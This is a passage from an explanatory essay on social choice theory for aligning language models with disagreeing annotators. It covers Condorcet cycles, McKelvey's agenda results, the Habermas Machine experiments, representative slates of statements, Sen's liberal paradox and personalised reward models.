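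When the lottery does mix opposing answers, it treats people equally only before the draw, because people who ask the same question get different answers by luck. One resident might read an argument for closing the city centre to cars, while her neighbour gets a refusal to take a view. In the running example, whichever response the model draws, two thirds of the annotators would prefer some other response.

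Brandl and Brandt illustrate their theorem with a case that avoids this problem. One hundred delegates choose between four budgets, and the rule gives the budgets weights of 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 and 0. Because money is divisible, the delegates can adopt the weighted average of the four as a single budget. Averaging the probabilities of several texts does not produce a text that combines them.

How much this matters depends on the responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* uses the example of summaries of the French Revolution, several of which may be good enough to beat all the rest. Few users would mind which of those they received. Halpern and colleagues note that drawing from a mixture of policies keeps output diverse over repeated use, which is valuable in creative work. For contested political questions or medical advice, a developer could draw one answer per prompt and give it to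 everybody. That would treat users alike, but a single random draw would decide what they all read.

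## Can a model write a compromise that ends the conflict?

Voters who dislike every candidate in an election have to wait for a better one to stand, but a developer whose annotators disagree about three responses can ask the model for a fourth that takes something from each, instead of drawing one of the three at random. If such a compromise always beat the other responses, cycles among the original three would no longer matter.

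### A fourth response

In the running example, annotator 1 wants an opinion on closing the city centre to cars, annotator 2 wants neutrality and annotator 3 wants brevity. Suppose the model writes a three-sentence response, m, that gives the main argument on each side and ends with a mild recommendation. If each annotator likes m less than their favourite but more than the other two responses, the rankings become ambc, bmca and cmab. Annotators 2 and 3 prefer m to a, annotators 1 and 3 prefer it to b, and annotators 1 and 2 prefer it to c. The cycle among a, b and c remains, but m beats all three by two votes to one, so it is a Condorcet winner.

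If each annotator likes m slightly less, so that the rankings are abmc, bcma and camb, each of the original responses beats m by two votes to one. If only annotator 3 moves m down to third place, m still beats b and c but loses to a. This creates a new cycle, in which a beats m, m beats c, and c beats a.

Arrow's theorem is consistent with all of these outcomes. Three annotators can rank four responses without ties in 24³ = 13,824 ways. Some of these profiles have a Condorcet winner and others do not, and a social welfare function has to produce a group ranking for every one. If the set of alternatives contained every possible string from the start, m was already in it, and writing m adds nothing. The hopeful argument is therefore a claim about people's preferences, that some text always beats all the others. The theorems neither rule out such a text nor guarantee that one exists.

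A compromise can lose a vote against every other response and still be the best by total utility, as response d was in the discussion of maximal lotteries. A developer who chose d for that reason would have to assume that the three annotators' utilities are measured in the same unit.

### Counter-proposals

A model that can write a compromise can also write a competing proposal. Suppose three people must divide £90 by majority vote, and each cares only about their own share. An even split gives them £30 each. Persons 1 and 2 prefer a division that gives them £45 each and person 3 nothing. Persons 1 and 3 prefer a third division, which gives person 1 £70, person 3 £20 and person 2 nothing. But persons 2 and 3 prefer the even split to the third division, so the majority preferences form a cycle in which each division loses to another.

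In every possible division, at least one person receives a positive amount, and the other two would both gain by taking it and sharing it between them. Better drafting therefore can't solve the problem. The same thing happens with a 90-word summary if three people each want as many words as possible about their own argument.

If person 2 thinks ahead, she might reject £45 because persons 1 and 3 would then have reason to cut her out. In *Stability of Decision Systems under Majority Rule*, Rubinstein (1980) studied voters who look one step ahead in this way before backing a counter-proposal. The even split can survive among such voters, since any division that two people prefer to it can lead to another that leaves one of them worse off than under the even split. Annotators who only pick the better of two texts do not reason this way.

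### Texts that differ in several ways

Disagreements about text are often less stark than disagreements about money, because people may want the same qualities in different amounts. If people disagree about only one quality, such as length, and each person likes a text less the further it is from their preferred length (single-peaked preferences), then the median favourite beats every other option in a majority vote. With two qualities, there may be no option that beats all the others.

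Suppose three annotators have Euclidean preferences, so each prefers texts closer to an ideal point, and the three ideal points form a triangle. If a text is not on the line through two annotators' ideal points, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both, so both will vote for the change. An unbeaten text would therefore have to lie on all three lines. No point does, so every text loses to some slightly different one.

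With more people, a text can be unbeaten if their ideal points balance around it. Roughly, for an odd number of people, one person's ideal point must be the text itself, and the others must pair off in exactly opposite directions from it. Charles Plott derived the necessary and sufficient conditions in 1967, and McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar describe them as highly restrictive in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (1980).

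For example, five annotators with ideal points at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −1) meet the condition at (0, 0), because any rival text is farther from at least one member of each opposing pair. If the fourth ideal point shifts to (0.1, 2), the condition fails, and a text at (0.03, −0.001) is closer than (0, 0) to three of the five. McKelvey and colleagues proved the corresponding result for a continuous population, where the share of people who want to move the text in any range of directions must equal the share who want to move it in the opposite directions.

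When every text loses to some other text, a series of majority votes can lead to almost any text. Richard McKelvey proved this for Euclidean preferences in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). In the table's example, the two coordinates might be a text's formality and its enthusiasm for closing the city centre, measured from a neutral starting point. The three annotators' ideal points are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), and the last three columns give the distance from each ideal point to the text.

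| Text | Who prefers it to the previous one | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| (6, 6) | 2 and 3 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| (6, −5) | 1 and 2 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 |
| (14, 3) | 2 and 3 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 |
| (−13, 3) | 1 and 3 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 14.8 |

Each text beats the one before it by two votes to one, yet all three annotators like the last text less than the first.

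McKelvey later extended the result well beyond Euclidean preferences. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), he showed that a chain of majority votes generally connects almost any two points, assuming only that utility functions are continuous and that no two people's preferences coincide locally. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore reach almost any point, including one that everybody likes less than some alternative.

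Fiorina and Shepsle (1980), in *Equilibrium, Disequilibrium, and the General Possibility of a Science of Politics*, report that some political scientists thought such results made a science of politics impossible, while others were less worried. The theorem proves that a path exists, but it doesn't show that anybody would follow it. To get from the first text in the table to the last, somebody has to choose each proposal carefully.

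Feld, Grofman and Miller used the yolk to measure how hard this is. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line with no more than half of the ideal points strictly on either side. For three people, it is the circle inscribed in the triangle of their ideal points. In the example, its radius is about 2.9. A text that wins a vote can be farther from the yolk's centre than the text it beats, but by no more than the yolk's diameter. Moving far from the centre therefore takes many votes when the yolk is small, and Feld and colleagues expect plausible sequences of votes to end near it. The yolk is small when many people's ideal points surround a common centre, but three equal factions at the corners of the triangle have the same yolk as three individuals.

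A compromise can therefore be stable in practice without being unbeatable. If the model writes eight texts and one beats the other seven, a ninth that would beat the winner may well exist, but nobody has asked the model to write it.

### Requiring more than a majority

A group can make its decisions more stable by requiring more than a bare majority to replace a text. Slutsky (1979), in *Equilibrium under α-Majority Voting*, extended Plott's analysis to other thresholds. The best-known result is in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, where Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) proved that a threshold of 64 per cent eliminates cycles if people's attitudes are similar enough. Their proof relies on assumptions about each person's preferences and about how preferences are distributed across the population. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, generalised the conditions and showed that no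 rival can get 64 per cent against the average person's favourite.

A simple case is a population with Euclidean preferences whose ideal points follow a normal distribution or are spread evenly over a region without dents or holes. If a text sits at the average ideal point, a rival text wins only the people on its own side of the boundary halfway between the two. For these distributions, the side containing the average always has at least 1/e of the people, or about 36.8 per cent, however many qualities the texts vary in. No rival can therefore win more than 63.2 per cent. If the ideal points are spread evenly over a triangle, the worst straight cut leaves 4/9 of the people with the average text, so a rival wins at most 5/9, or 55.6 per cent.

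The running example does not meet these conditions. Three equal groups have the rankings abc, bca and cab, so each majority in the cycle is 66.7 per cent, and a 64 per cent rule would not prevent the cycle. Caplin and Nalebuff point out that without restrictions on preferences, cycles are possible at any threshold below 100 per cent. For example, when 100 people divide a sum of money, 99 of them can gain by splitting the hundredth person's share among themselves.

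A higher threshold also favours whichever text is already in place. If y is in place, a 64 per cent rule keeps it even when 60 per cent of people prefer x. With a language model, the text already in place might be the first draft. The rule also gives up Arrow's condition of social ordering, because it can treat x and y as tied, and y and z as tied, while ranking x above z.

People's preferences about text probably cluster around a single point for some prompts but not others, and this would have to be measured. Preferred recipe length may well cluster around one value. On abortion or immigration, people often hold opposing positions, with fewer in the middle, so the average position may appeal to hardly anyone.

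### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind has run the largest experiments on written compromises. Bakker and co-authors built the first version of its system in 2022 and tried several formulas for combining people's preferences, according to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). The formulas ranged from giving everyone equal weight to considering only the person who disagreed most. Suppose five people score one statement at 7, 7, 7, 7 and 2, and another at 5 each. The equal-weight formula picks the first statement because its total is 30 rather than 25, while the other formula picks the second because its lowest score is 5 rather than 2. Both formulas assume that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, which the paper calls questionable.

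The successor, named the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses rankings instead (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). Each member of a small group, usually five people, spends five minutes writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model trained for the task writes many candidate statements for the group, for example 32. A personalised reward model then uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the candidates. The system combines the predicted rankings and shows the group the highest-ranked statements. Participants rank these themselves, criticise the winner in writing, and rank a new set of statements that the model has revised in response.

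The system combines rankings with a rule such as the Schulze method. Of the twelve annotators in the discussion of maximal lotteries, three have the ranking abc, five bca and four cab. Response a beats b by 7 votes to 5, b beats c by 8 to 4, and c beats a by 9 to 3. The Schulze method compares chains of majority wins, where each chain is as strong as its weakest win. The chain from b through c to a has a strength of 8, and the direct win of a over b has a strength of 7, so b ranks above a. In the same way, b ranks above c and c above a, so b wins.

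This method always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one, and near-identical statements don't split the vote as long as people rank them next to each other. But Arrow's theorem still applies. If c were unavailable, a would beat b by 7 votes to 5, so the method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). In the running example's equal cycle, it produces a three-way tie.

In the main comparison with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 439 participants in 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus for each statement that their group liked most. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105, but participants still endorsed the machine's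 more strongly once the researchers controlled for length. The mediators were not professionals, and this comparison had no round of criticism.

The 56 per cent figure compares one compromise with another, so it doesn't show whether people prefer a compromise to their own position. Other experiments provide more direct evidence from a survey at the end of each round. Participants chose the final group statement as the best expression of their current view in 66.6 per cent of cases, and the opinion they had written themselves in 33.3 per cent. In the running example, many of them would rank m first, not second. The comparison somewhat favours the group statement, because participants had only five minutes to write their own opinions, which averaged 65 words.

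Across three sets of experiments with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred a statement revised after criticism to the first winner 68, 64 and 66 per cent of the time, so the first compromise could be beaten. Seeing the revised statement later doesn't explain this preference, because in a further experiment groups ranked revisions that used their criticisms above revisions that ignored them. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the process finds meaningful common ground. That is plausible, but the experiments ended after one revision. To distinguish steady improvement from a path like McKelvey's, researchers would have to run several more rounds and then ask people to compare the last statement with the earlier ones.

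Part of the agreement came from people changing their minds. Tessler and colleagues measured how far each group leaned to one side of a question, from 0 for an even split to 100 for unanimity. The average rose by about eight points after people used the machine, but did not change in a separate set of 75 groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. Arrow's theorem takes preferences as given, so changing them is a different route from finding a text that suits them as they are. If discussion turns a cyclic profile into one with a Condorcet winner, choosing by vote becomes easier. A high rate of agreement afterwards doesn't guarantee a Condorcet winner, though, because average support for each side doesn't show how people rank three or more options.

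Choosing between statements mattered more than writing them. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, tests that removed parts of the system found that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the results. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) notes that the machine infers people's preferences at this stage and does not ask for them. Participants vote only on the statements that survive, so their choice depends partly on predictions they never see. (Control over which texts people get to consider is also an opportunity for manipulation.)

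Tessler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a representative sample of 200 people from the United Kingdom, who met online for three weekly sessions, and found similar levels of endorsement. But all their groups were small. The researchers expect the method to work for hundreds of people because newer models can process that many opinions at once, but finding a statement that hundreds of people accept is harder than fitting their opinions into a model's memory. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies another limit, that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them.

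### Writing a consensus one word-piece at a time

The Habermas Machine applies a voting rule only after a language model has written the candidate statements. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) object that this lets the model shape the available options in ways nobody can inspect, and they instead build fairness into the process of generating the statement.

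Blair and Larson represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. They assume that the more likely the model is to write a text, the more the person likes it. All possible statements form a tree that branches wherever the writer chooses the next word-piece. Blair and Larson offer two ways of using the tree, one to produce a lottery over statements and the other to produce a single statement.

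Maximising the product of everyone's expected utilities produces a lottery over complete statements that is in the *ex-ante core*. This fairness condition gives each group control over a share of the probability equal to its share of the people. It requires that no group can use its share to make a lottery that at least one of its members prefers and none likes less. The best lottery over complete statements then determines how likely each next word-piece should be.

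Suppose each of three people values their own favourite text at 1, the other two people's favourites at 0, and a compromise at u. Maximising the product of their expected values means always writing the compromise if u is greater than 1/3, and choosing one of the three favourites at random if u is less than 1/3.

That test is hard for long texts to pass because Blair and Larson define a text's utility as its probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its word-pieces. Suppose a compromise has 100 word-pieces, each 10 per cent less likely under a person's model than the corresponding piece of her favourite text. Its utility to her is then 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, times that of her favourite. In the three-person example, the lottery would never produce the compromise, even though she might barely notice the difference between the two texts.

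The tree also grows too fast to search. With only two options for each word-piece, there are about 10³⁰ texts of 100 pieces. Blair and Larson checked their guarantee on a small artificial tree with three options at each of four steps, or 81 statements. For longer texts, they suggest choosing several word-pieces at a time, which leaves fewer statements. The guarantee then covers only the statements that remain, so a group might still prefer one that was left out. Blair and Larson prove that leaving statements out can make the result arbitrarily worse.

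To produce one statement, they search for the text that maximizes the lowest probability any person's model gives it. They tested this on three questions from the Habermas Machine data, measuring the text's perplexity for the least satisfied person, where lower is better. A perplexity of 3 means that, on average, each word-piece is about as hard for her model to predict as a choice among three equally likely options.

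| Method | Average perplexity for the least satisfied person |
|---|---|
| Beam search, which keeps the four best partial texts at each step | 2.87 |
| Looking four word-pieces ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete samples | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

These figures don't show that people would prefer the new statements. The search methods optimise the same quantity that the test measures, and nobody was asked to rate the results. The original machine is also at a disadvantage because a different language model wrote its statements. Blair and Larson compared the model's probabilities with ratings that 42 people had given to statements about abortion. The correlation improved when the model saw more of each person's opinion, but they describe it as still somewhat low. They have no fairness guarantee for single statements,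 and they recommend using the texts as material for discussion rather than as binding decisions.

### Agreeing on words but not on what to do

People can endorse the same sentence because they read it differently. Suppose a council must choose between closing the city centre to cars completely, closing it at weekends and charging drivers to enter. Three residents' rankings of these policies form a cycle. A model then writes, "The city should reduce traffic in the centre in a way that works for everyone." If each resident takes this to mean her own favourite policy, the sentence beats each policy by two votes to none, with the third resident indifferent. But the official who carries it out must still choose one of the three policies, and whichever one that is, a majority will prefer another.

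Vague wording is less of a problem when no decision depends on the text. If a user asks for an overview of the debate about cars, the best response may be a statement that every side finds accurate. When the text is supposed to guide a decision, vague wording leaves the choice to whoever interprets it.

Training for approval could make vagueness more common, for the same reason that critics expect the Borda rule to reward blandness. Blair and Larson describe a similar risk when a model writes one word-piece at a time. If no next word-piece suits everyone, a method that looks only one step ahead may keep choosing uninformative ones that avoid commitment. Looking farther ahead can help, because a statement with a controversial start may become acceptable to everyone once it is qualified. But a measure based on predictability may also reward stock phrases.

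The Habermas Machine's statements do not seem especially vague. A separate panel of 155 people judged them clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. Opinions on specific policies also changed, though views on Brexit did not. In the representative sample, the share who wanted to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent.

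But people who endorsed a statement often still disagreed about the question. In the first of the three main sets of experiments, the share of groups whose members were all on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, so more than 60 per cent were still divided after agreeing on a winning statement. Tessler and colleagues suggest that people may endorse a statement because they think the process was fair, and call this a form of "settled disagreement". That is a real achievement for a discussion, but a council that reaches it still has to decide what to do.

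Evidence about minority views is mixed. Tessler and colleagues used an embedding to place each opinion and group statement on a line from disagreement to agreement, then estimated how much weight each statement gave to the minority's position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. The first statements gave their views a weight of 0.29, and the statements written after the round of criticism gave them 0.36, so the machine did not simply repeat the majority's view.

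However, the embedding is a rough measure. Its scores correlated at 0.64 with people's own ratings of their positions, and a statement could move towards the minority on this scale by describing the minority's concerns without recommending anything the minority wanted. The panel found no significant difference between the machine and the human mediators in whether statements included the minority's view. As people's opinions shifted, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent.

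Other critics question whether consensus should be the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, studies what idea of deliberation is built into the machine. The choices of training target, data and voting rule each reflect a view of what deliberation is for, so a developer who trains a model to maximise endorsement is treating endorsement as the goal.

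Researchers could test for hidden disagreement by asking everyone who endorses a statement which policy it recommends. If the answers differ, the statement has not settled the matter. Instead of one compromise, a developer could show several statements that represent different parts of the group. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that one could also prompt the Habermas Machine to highlight where people disagree. People on every side may accept an accurate description of their disagreement. Such a description would probably satisfy annotator 2, who wants neutrality, but it would not give annotator 1 the opinion they asked for.

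## Do several answers, or a different answer for each user, avoid the collective choice?

Arrow's theorem is about a single ranking for the whole group, but a developer may not need one. The model could show a slate, a short list of answers that represent different parts of the group, or give each user the answer that user prefers.

Offering a slate of responses does not by itself avoid Arrow's theorem. Three responses can form seven slates, and if people might rank those slates in any order, the theorem applies to the slates. A slate helps only if the developer judges it by whether it represents people fairly, instead of looking for the slate the group likes best. Several slates can pass that test without anyone having to rank them.

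### How to write a representative slate

On platforms such as Polis and Remesh, as *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes, participants write short statements and evaluate one another's. A slate drawn from these can contain only what somebody has submitted. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, instead count every well-formed statement on the topic as a candidate. No algorithm can list them all, so theirs puts two kinds of query to a language model:

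- A discriminative query names a person and a statement, and the model predicts how highly that person would rate it.
- A generative query names a group and a number r, and the model writes the statement whose r-th highest rating in the group is as high as possible. If r is the size of the group, this means pleasing the least satisfied member. If r is 1, pleasing one member is enough.

Suppose a developer wants five statements to represent 100 people. The algorithm works as follows:

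1. Ask for the statement whose 20th-highest rating, among the people not yet represented, is as high as possible.
2. Add it to the slate.
3. Predict everyone's rating of it, and match it to the 20 remaining people who rate it highest.
4. Set those 20 people aside and repeat until there are five statements.

The resulting slate satisfies a condition that Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation (BJR). With n people and k statements, it must be possible to match each statement to n/k people, up to rounding, so that no group has a valid complaint. A group of at least n/k people has a valid complaint if, for some statement α, on or off the slate, and some rating level θ, every member rates α at θ or higher and their own matched statement below θ.

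To see why the algorithm works, suppose 20 people claim a valid complaint about a missing statement α. Consider the first round in which the algorithm matched one of them. All 20 were still waiting when that round began, so α would have received at least 20 ratings of θ or higher. The algorithm chose a statement that did at least as well, so everyone matched to it rated it θ or higher. One of those people belongs to the group, so the complaint is not valid. This argument applies to every possible statement, including those nobody has written.

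### Why the ratings must be comparable

If the test dropped θ and let n/k people complain whenever they all prefer some other statement to their own, sometimes no slate would pass. Fish and colleagues show this with an example that contains the kind of cycle that can leave majority voting without a winner.

Suppose six people want a slate of three statements, and they form two trios that each care about three different statements. In one trio, the members rank their statements abc, bca and cab. The other trio's rankings of its own statements follow the same pattern. Everyone rates their first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0, and rates the other trio's statements 0. Since the slate has only three places, one trio gets at most one of its statements. If that statement is a, the people with the rankings bca and cab both prefer c, and two of the six people are enough to claim one of the three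 places. If it is b or c, another pair has the same complaint.

BJR permits this slate if the person with the ranking cab is matched to a. She rates that statement 1, and the other person rates c only 1, so no level θ gives them both a complaint. But this compares one person's rating of 1 with another's, so BJR assumes that people's satisfaction levels are comparable. The algorithm's choices can change merely because one person rates more harshly than the others.

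### Searching an unlimited set of statements

The number of possible statements matters here, although it made no difference to Arrow's theorem. A generative query has to include information about everyone in the group. A large population will not fit into a prompt, but asking about smaller groups can fail. Suppose all 100 people like one statement, and for every group of 16 there is another statement that only those 16 like. When a developer asks about 16 people or fewer, the model may always return one of the narrow statements. Five of these please at most 80 people, leaving at least 20 who have a valid complaint because they all like the popular statement.

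Fish and colleagues consider such an abundance of narrow statements implausible. They measure the complexity of people's preferences by the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of people in which every subset has a statement that all its members, and no one else in the set, rate at or above some level. If this number is finite, the developer can query random samples whose size does not grow with the population. For texts of w English words, it is at most about 20w, so a length limit makes it finite.

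The required sample is proportional to k⁴(d + ln(k/δ)), where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For five statements of 50 words and a δ of one in a million, this bound on d makes the expression about 630,000. If opinions vary along only three dimensions, it is about 12,000. Both figures must still be multiplied by an unspecified constant, so the theorem shows that the method can scale to a whole country, but not that a small sample is enough.

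### A slate on abortion policy

In August 2024, Fish and colleagues recruited 100 US residents, balanced by gender and 2020 voting behaviour to reflect the population. Participants answered four open questions about abortion, summarised their position in three sentences, and rated how well five example statements captured their view, from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally").

OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the queries. It predicted participants' unseen ratings of an example statement with an average error of 0.93 points. It was poor at finding groups of people who could agree, so the researchers found the groups by clustering and used GPT-4o only to write a statement for each one.

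Three of the five statements in the slate were clearly pro-choice and one was pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but support for legal access in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people then rated these statements and five others, which GPT-4o had written in a single step after reading all the original answers. For each slate, the researchers matched 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating.

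| | Algorithm's slate | GPT-4o in a single step |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
| People represented "exceptionally" | 54 | 50 |
| People represented "excellently" | 30 | 28 |
| People represented less than "well" | 1 | 3 |

The algorithm's slate represented 84 people excellently or exceptionally, compared with 78 for the simpler method's. Matching people to statements after seeing their ratings inflates both numbers. The difference is small, so the study is better evidence that five statements can represent most people's views than that the algorithm is needed to write them.

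Nobody can check BJR against every possible statement, so the researchers tested each slate against the five statements in the other. A complaint is valid only if it comes from a group of at least 20 people. The largest group with a complaint about the algorithm's slate had five members, who preferred a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases. The largest group with a complaint about the simpler slate had nine. For high-stakes uses, Fish and colleagues suggest also having participants vote on one another's statements, and adopting the slate only if none of those statements reveals a violation.

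### Imperfect queries and a word limit

The theorem assumes that the model answers every query perfectly, and the algorithm fixes the number of statements but not their length. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) allows for imperfect answers and limits the total number of words in the slate. Each group controls a share of the words equal to its share of the people, so a 40-word statement in a 160-word slate needs the support of a quarter of the people. Starting at the top rating level, its algorithm tries different lengths and adds a statement whenever the people who rate it at that level control enough words to cover its length. It then sets those people aside, and lowers the required rating when no statement qualifies.

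The guarantee gets weaker as the queries get worse. Suppose predicted ratings can be wrong by one level. Suppose also that generative queries find only 80 per cent of the achievable support and effectively search only texts up to 80 per cent of the allowed length. The theorem then rules out a group's complaint only if the group is at least 1/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 1.56, times the normal size and every member rates their matched statement more than two levels below θ. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the two levels, and that the size requirement is close to the best possible.

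They tested their system, PROSE, on three sets of drug reviews and on comments from a public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. Its average scores ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 6, while those of four simpler methods ranged from 2.54 to 3.28. PROSE had the highest average on every dataset, and 14 of the 16 differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. No people rated these slates. GPT-4o predicted each person's rating, using a different prompt from the one PROSE used. For the obesity drug, a slate that GPT-4o wrote without reading any of the reviews scored 3.15, not far below PROSE's 3.39.

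PROSE did not eliminate valid complaints. When the researchers tested its slates against 100 other statements per dataset, they found a violation for 5 to 19 per cent of those statements, compared with 13 to 68 per cent for the other methods.

Developers could also build a slate each time a user sends a prompt. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) takes this approach and aims for viewpoints that represent a given set of simulations.

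### What a slate leaves undecided

Proportional representation protects large groups that agree, but it does not guarantee a statement to a group smaller than n/k. The five people who wanted a total ban on abortion were too few to be guaranteed a statement in a slate of five. A longer slate would represent smaller groups but take longer to read.

A balanced slate shows how common each view is only by how much space it gives that view. Boehmer and colleagues illustrate this with nine people who hold one opinion and one who holds the opposite. Balance requires nine tenths of the words to go to the majority's opinion. Without that requirement, a slate could give each opinion a tenth of the word budget, and readers might conclude that the two were equally common. An editor could easily lose this information by turning the abortion slate into one list of typical answers, an option that Conitzer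 and colleagues mention, and merging the three pro-choice statements because they overlap. The list would then have one item for each position, and readers could not tell which was most common.

BJR also doesn't determine the order of the statements. Readers may pay most attention to whatever comes first, but sorting by support does not help when each statement represents the same number of people. Asking everyone to rank three or more statements would bring back Arrow's problem, and so would asking which statement should become policy.

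BJR also depends only on how people rate the statement matched to them. In the running example, a slate of a, b and c satisfies BJR because it includes each annotator's favourite. But annotator 3, who wanted one line, has to read past a page of argument. The obvious remedy is to show each annotator only their own favourite.

### When personalisation harms nobody

If three users can each get a, b or c, there are 27 ways to assign the responses. Suppose each user cares only about the response they get. Then giving annotator 1 response a, annotator 2 response b and annotator 3 response c is at least as good for everyone as any other assignment, so they have no disagreement to settle.

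This is consistent with Arrow's theorem. Three of the 27 assignments give everybody the same response, and people could rank those three in any order. The theorem would therefore still apply to a social welfare function that ranked all 27. Personalisation works because the developer needs only the best assignment, and everyone agrees which one that is.

The agreement disappears once people care which answers other people get. Annotator 2 might think that every resident should read a neutral answer before the city votes on closing its centre to cars. A parent may object to the answer a model gives someone else's child, and nearly everyone cares whether it helps a stranger build a weapon. If people can rank the 27 assignments in any order, they can disagree about assignments just as they did about responses.

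### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970, Amartya Sen showed that unanimity can conflict with letting people decide their own affairs. Suppose a model can send Ann and Ben each a neutral summary or a one-sided essay in favour of banning cars. Ann finds the essay misleading and wants neither of them to get it. If one of them must, she would rather get it herself, because she trusts herself not to be persuaded. Ben likes the essay and would most like Ann to get it, because he thinks she needs persuading. His second choice is to get it himself, and his last is that neither of them gets it.

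Suppose each has the final say over their own response, taking the other's as given. Every option is then ruled out.

| Who gets the essay | Why the rule cannot choose this |
|---|---|
| Only Ann | She would rather get the summary |
| Only Ben | Both would rather Ann got it instead |
| Neither | Ben would rather get the essay |

Sending it to both does not help if Ann would rather have the summary whatever Ben gets.

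Sen proved that if people can have any preferences, no rule can always choose something, respect unanimity, and give each of at least two people the final say over at least one pair of alternatives. Mishra calls this result stronger than Arrow's because it does not need transitivity or independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). But it replaces the ban on dictators with a more demanding condition about rights, so neither theorem generalizes the other.

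Personalisation gives up unanimity. If Ann and Ben each get the answer they want for themselves, Ann gets the summary and Ben gets the essay, even though both would prefer that Ann get the essay and Ben the summary.

### Does the paradox rule out democratic training?

Mishra argues that giving each user a different answer avoids the collective choice. He concludes that RLHF cannot democratically respect the private ethical preferences of more than one annotator, so no model can be aligned with everyone. His example of such a preference is a student's wish not to encounter language that she considers racist. He recommends building models narrowly aligned with particular groups of users.

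His illustration does not produce the contradiction. The possible outputs are that a political party is fascist (output 1), that it is not (output 2), and that the matter is complicated (output 3). From best to worst, annotator A ranks them 3, 1, 2, and annotator B ranks them 2, 3, 1. Both prefer output 3 to output 1, which rules out output 1. B has the right to choose between outputs 2 and 3 and prefers output 2, which rules out output 3. Nothing rules out output 2. The contradiction would arise if B's ranking were 1, 2, 3 and A had the final say between outputs 1 and 3.

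Mishra's argument also has a more serious problem, which a better example would not fix. If one model gives everybody the same answer, the choice between two answers is not anyone's private matter. If A has the final say over what the model says about the party, A also decides what B reads. Rights of Sen's kind make sense only if the model can answer people differently, and in that case separate models do not avoid the paradox. Ann and Ben could each have their own model and still disagree about who should get the essay. Narrow alignment works well when groups do not mind what other groups are told, but the paradox does not arise in that case anyway.

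A developer could respond to Sen's theorem by weakening one of its conditions, and there are several ways to do this. The developer could ignore unanimous preferences that depend on wishes about other people's responses, and let Ben have the essay. This is reasonable for matters of taste, but less so when a response could harm someone else. The developer could also let people trade their rights. Ann could agree to take the essay if Ben takes the summary, an outcome they both prefer. The agreement would be hard to enforce, because Ann could leave the essay unread and Ben could get the essay from another model. Finally, the developer could restrict the rights, for example by letting users choose the tone of an answer but not its factual claims.

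Finally, the preferences that create this conflict may be rare. If Ben cared only about his own response, he would no longer want Ann to get the essay instead of him, and sending it only to him would violate neither unanimity nor anyone's rights.

### Separate reward models and the limits of personalisation

Developers rarely have enough data to train a separate model for each user. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that group annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices, then train a reward model for each group. Another method looks for a small set of reward models that together reproduce the observed comparisons, without grouping annotators. In the running example, three equally weighted reward models with the rankings abc, bca and cab reproduce every two-to-one majority exactly, which no single set of scores can do.

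However, the developer may not be able to identify the groups from the comparisons. If people split evenly on every pair, half the population might rank the responses abc and half cba, or half might rank them bac and half cab. Two reward models could represent either population, but the developer cannot tell from pairwise data which pair of models is right.

Dividing people into groups also leaves disagreements within each group. If a demographic group includes all three annotators from the running example, the same cycle arises for its reward model. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers can form groups in advance, such as one per country, or after collecting feedback. They warn that separate systems may divide people unnecessarily and may not fit existing institutions, for instance when a national government needs one system for all its citizens. Systems with different goals may also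 conflict with one another.

Finer personalisation describes each user's reward function using a few dimensions shared by all users. For example, a developer could train a few common reward components, such as brevity and warmth, then estimate how much weight a user gives each from a handful of that user's choices. Halpern and colleagues note that such personalisation risks narrowing what people read and reinforcing what they already believe, and that these risks have led to calls to limit it.

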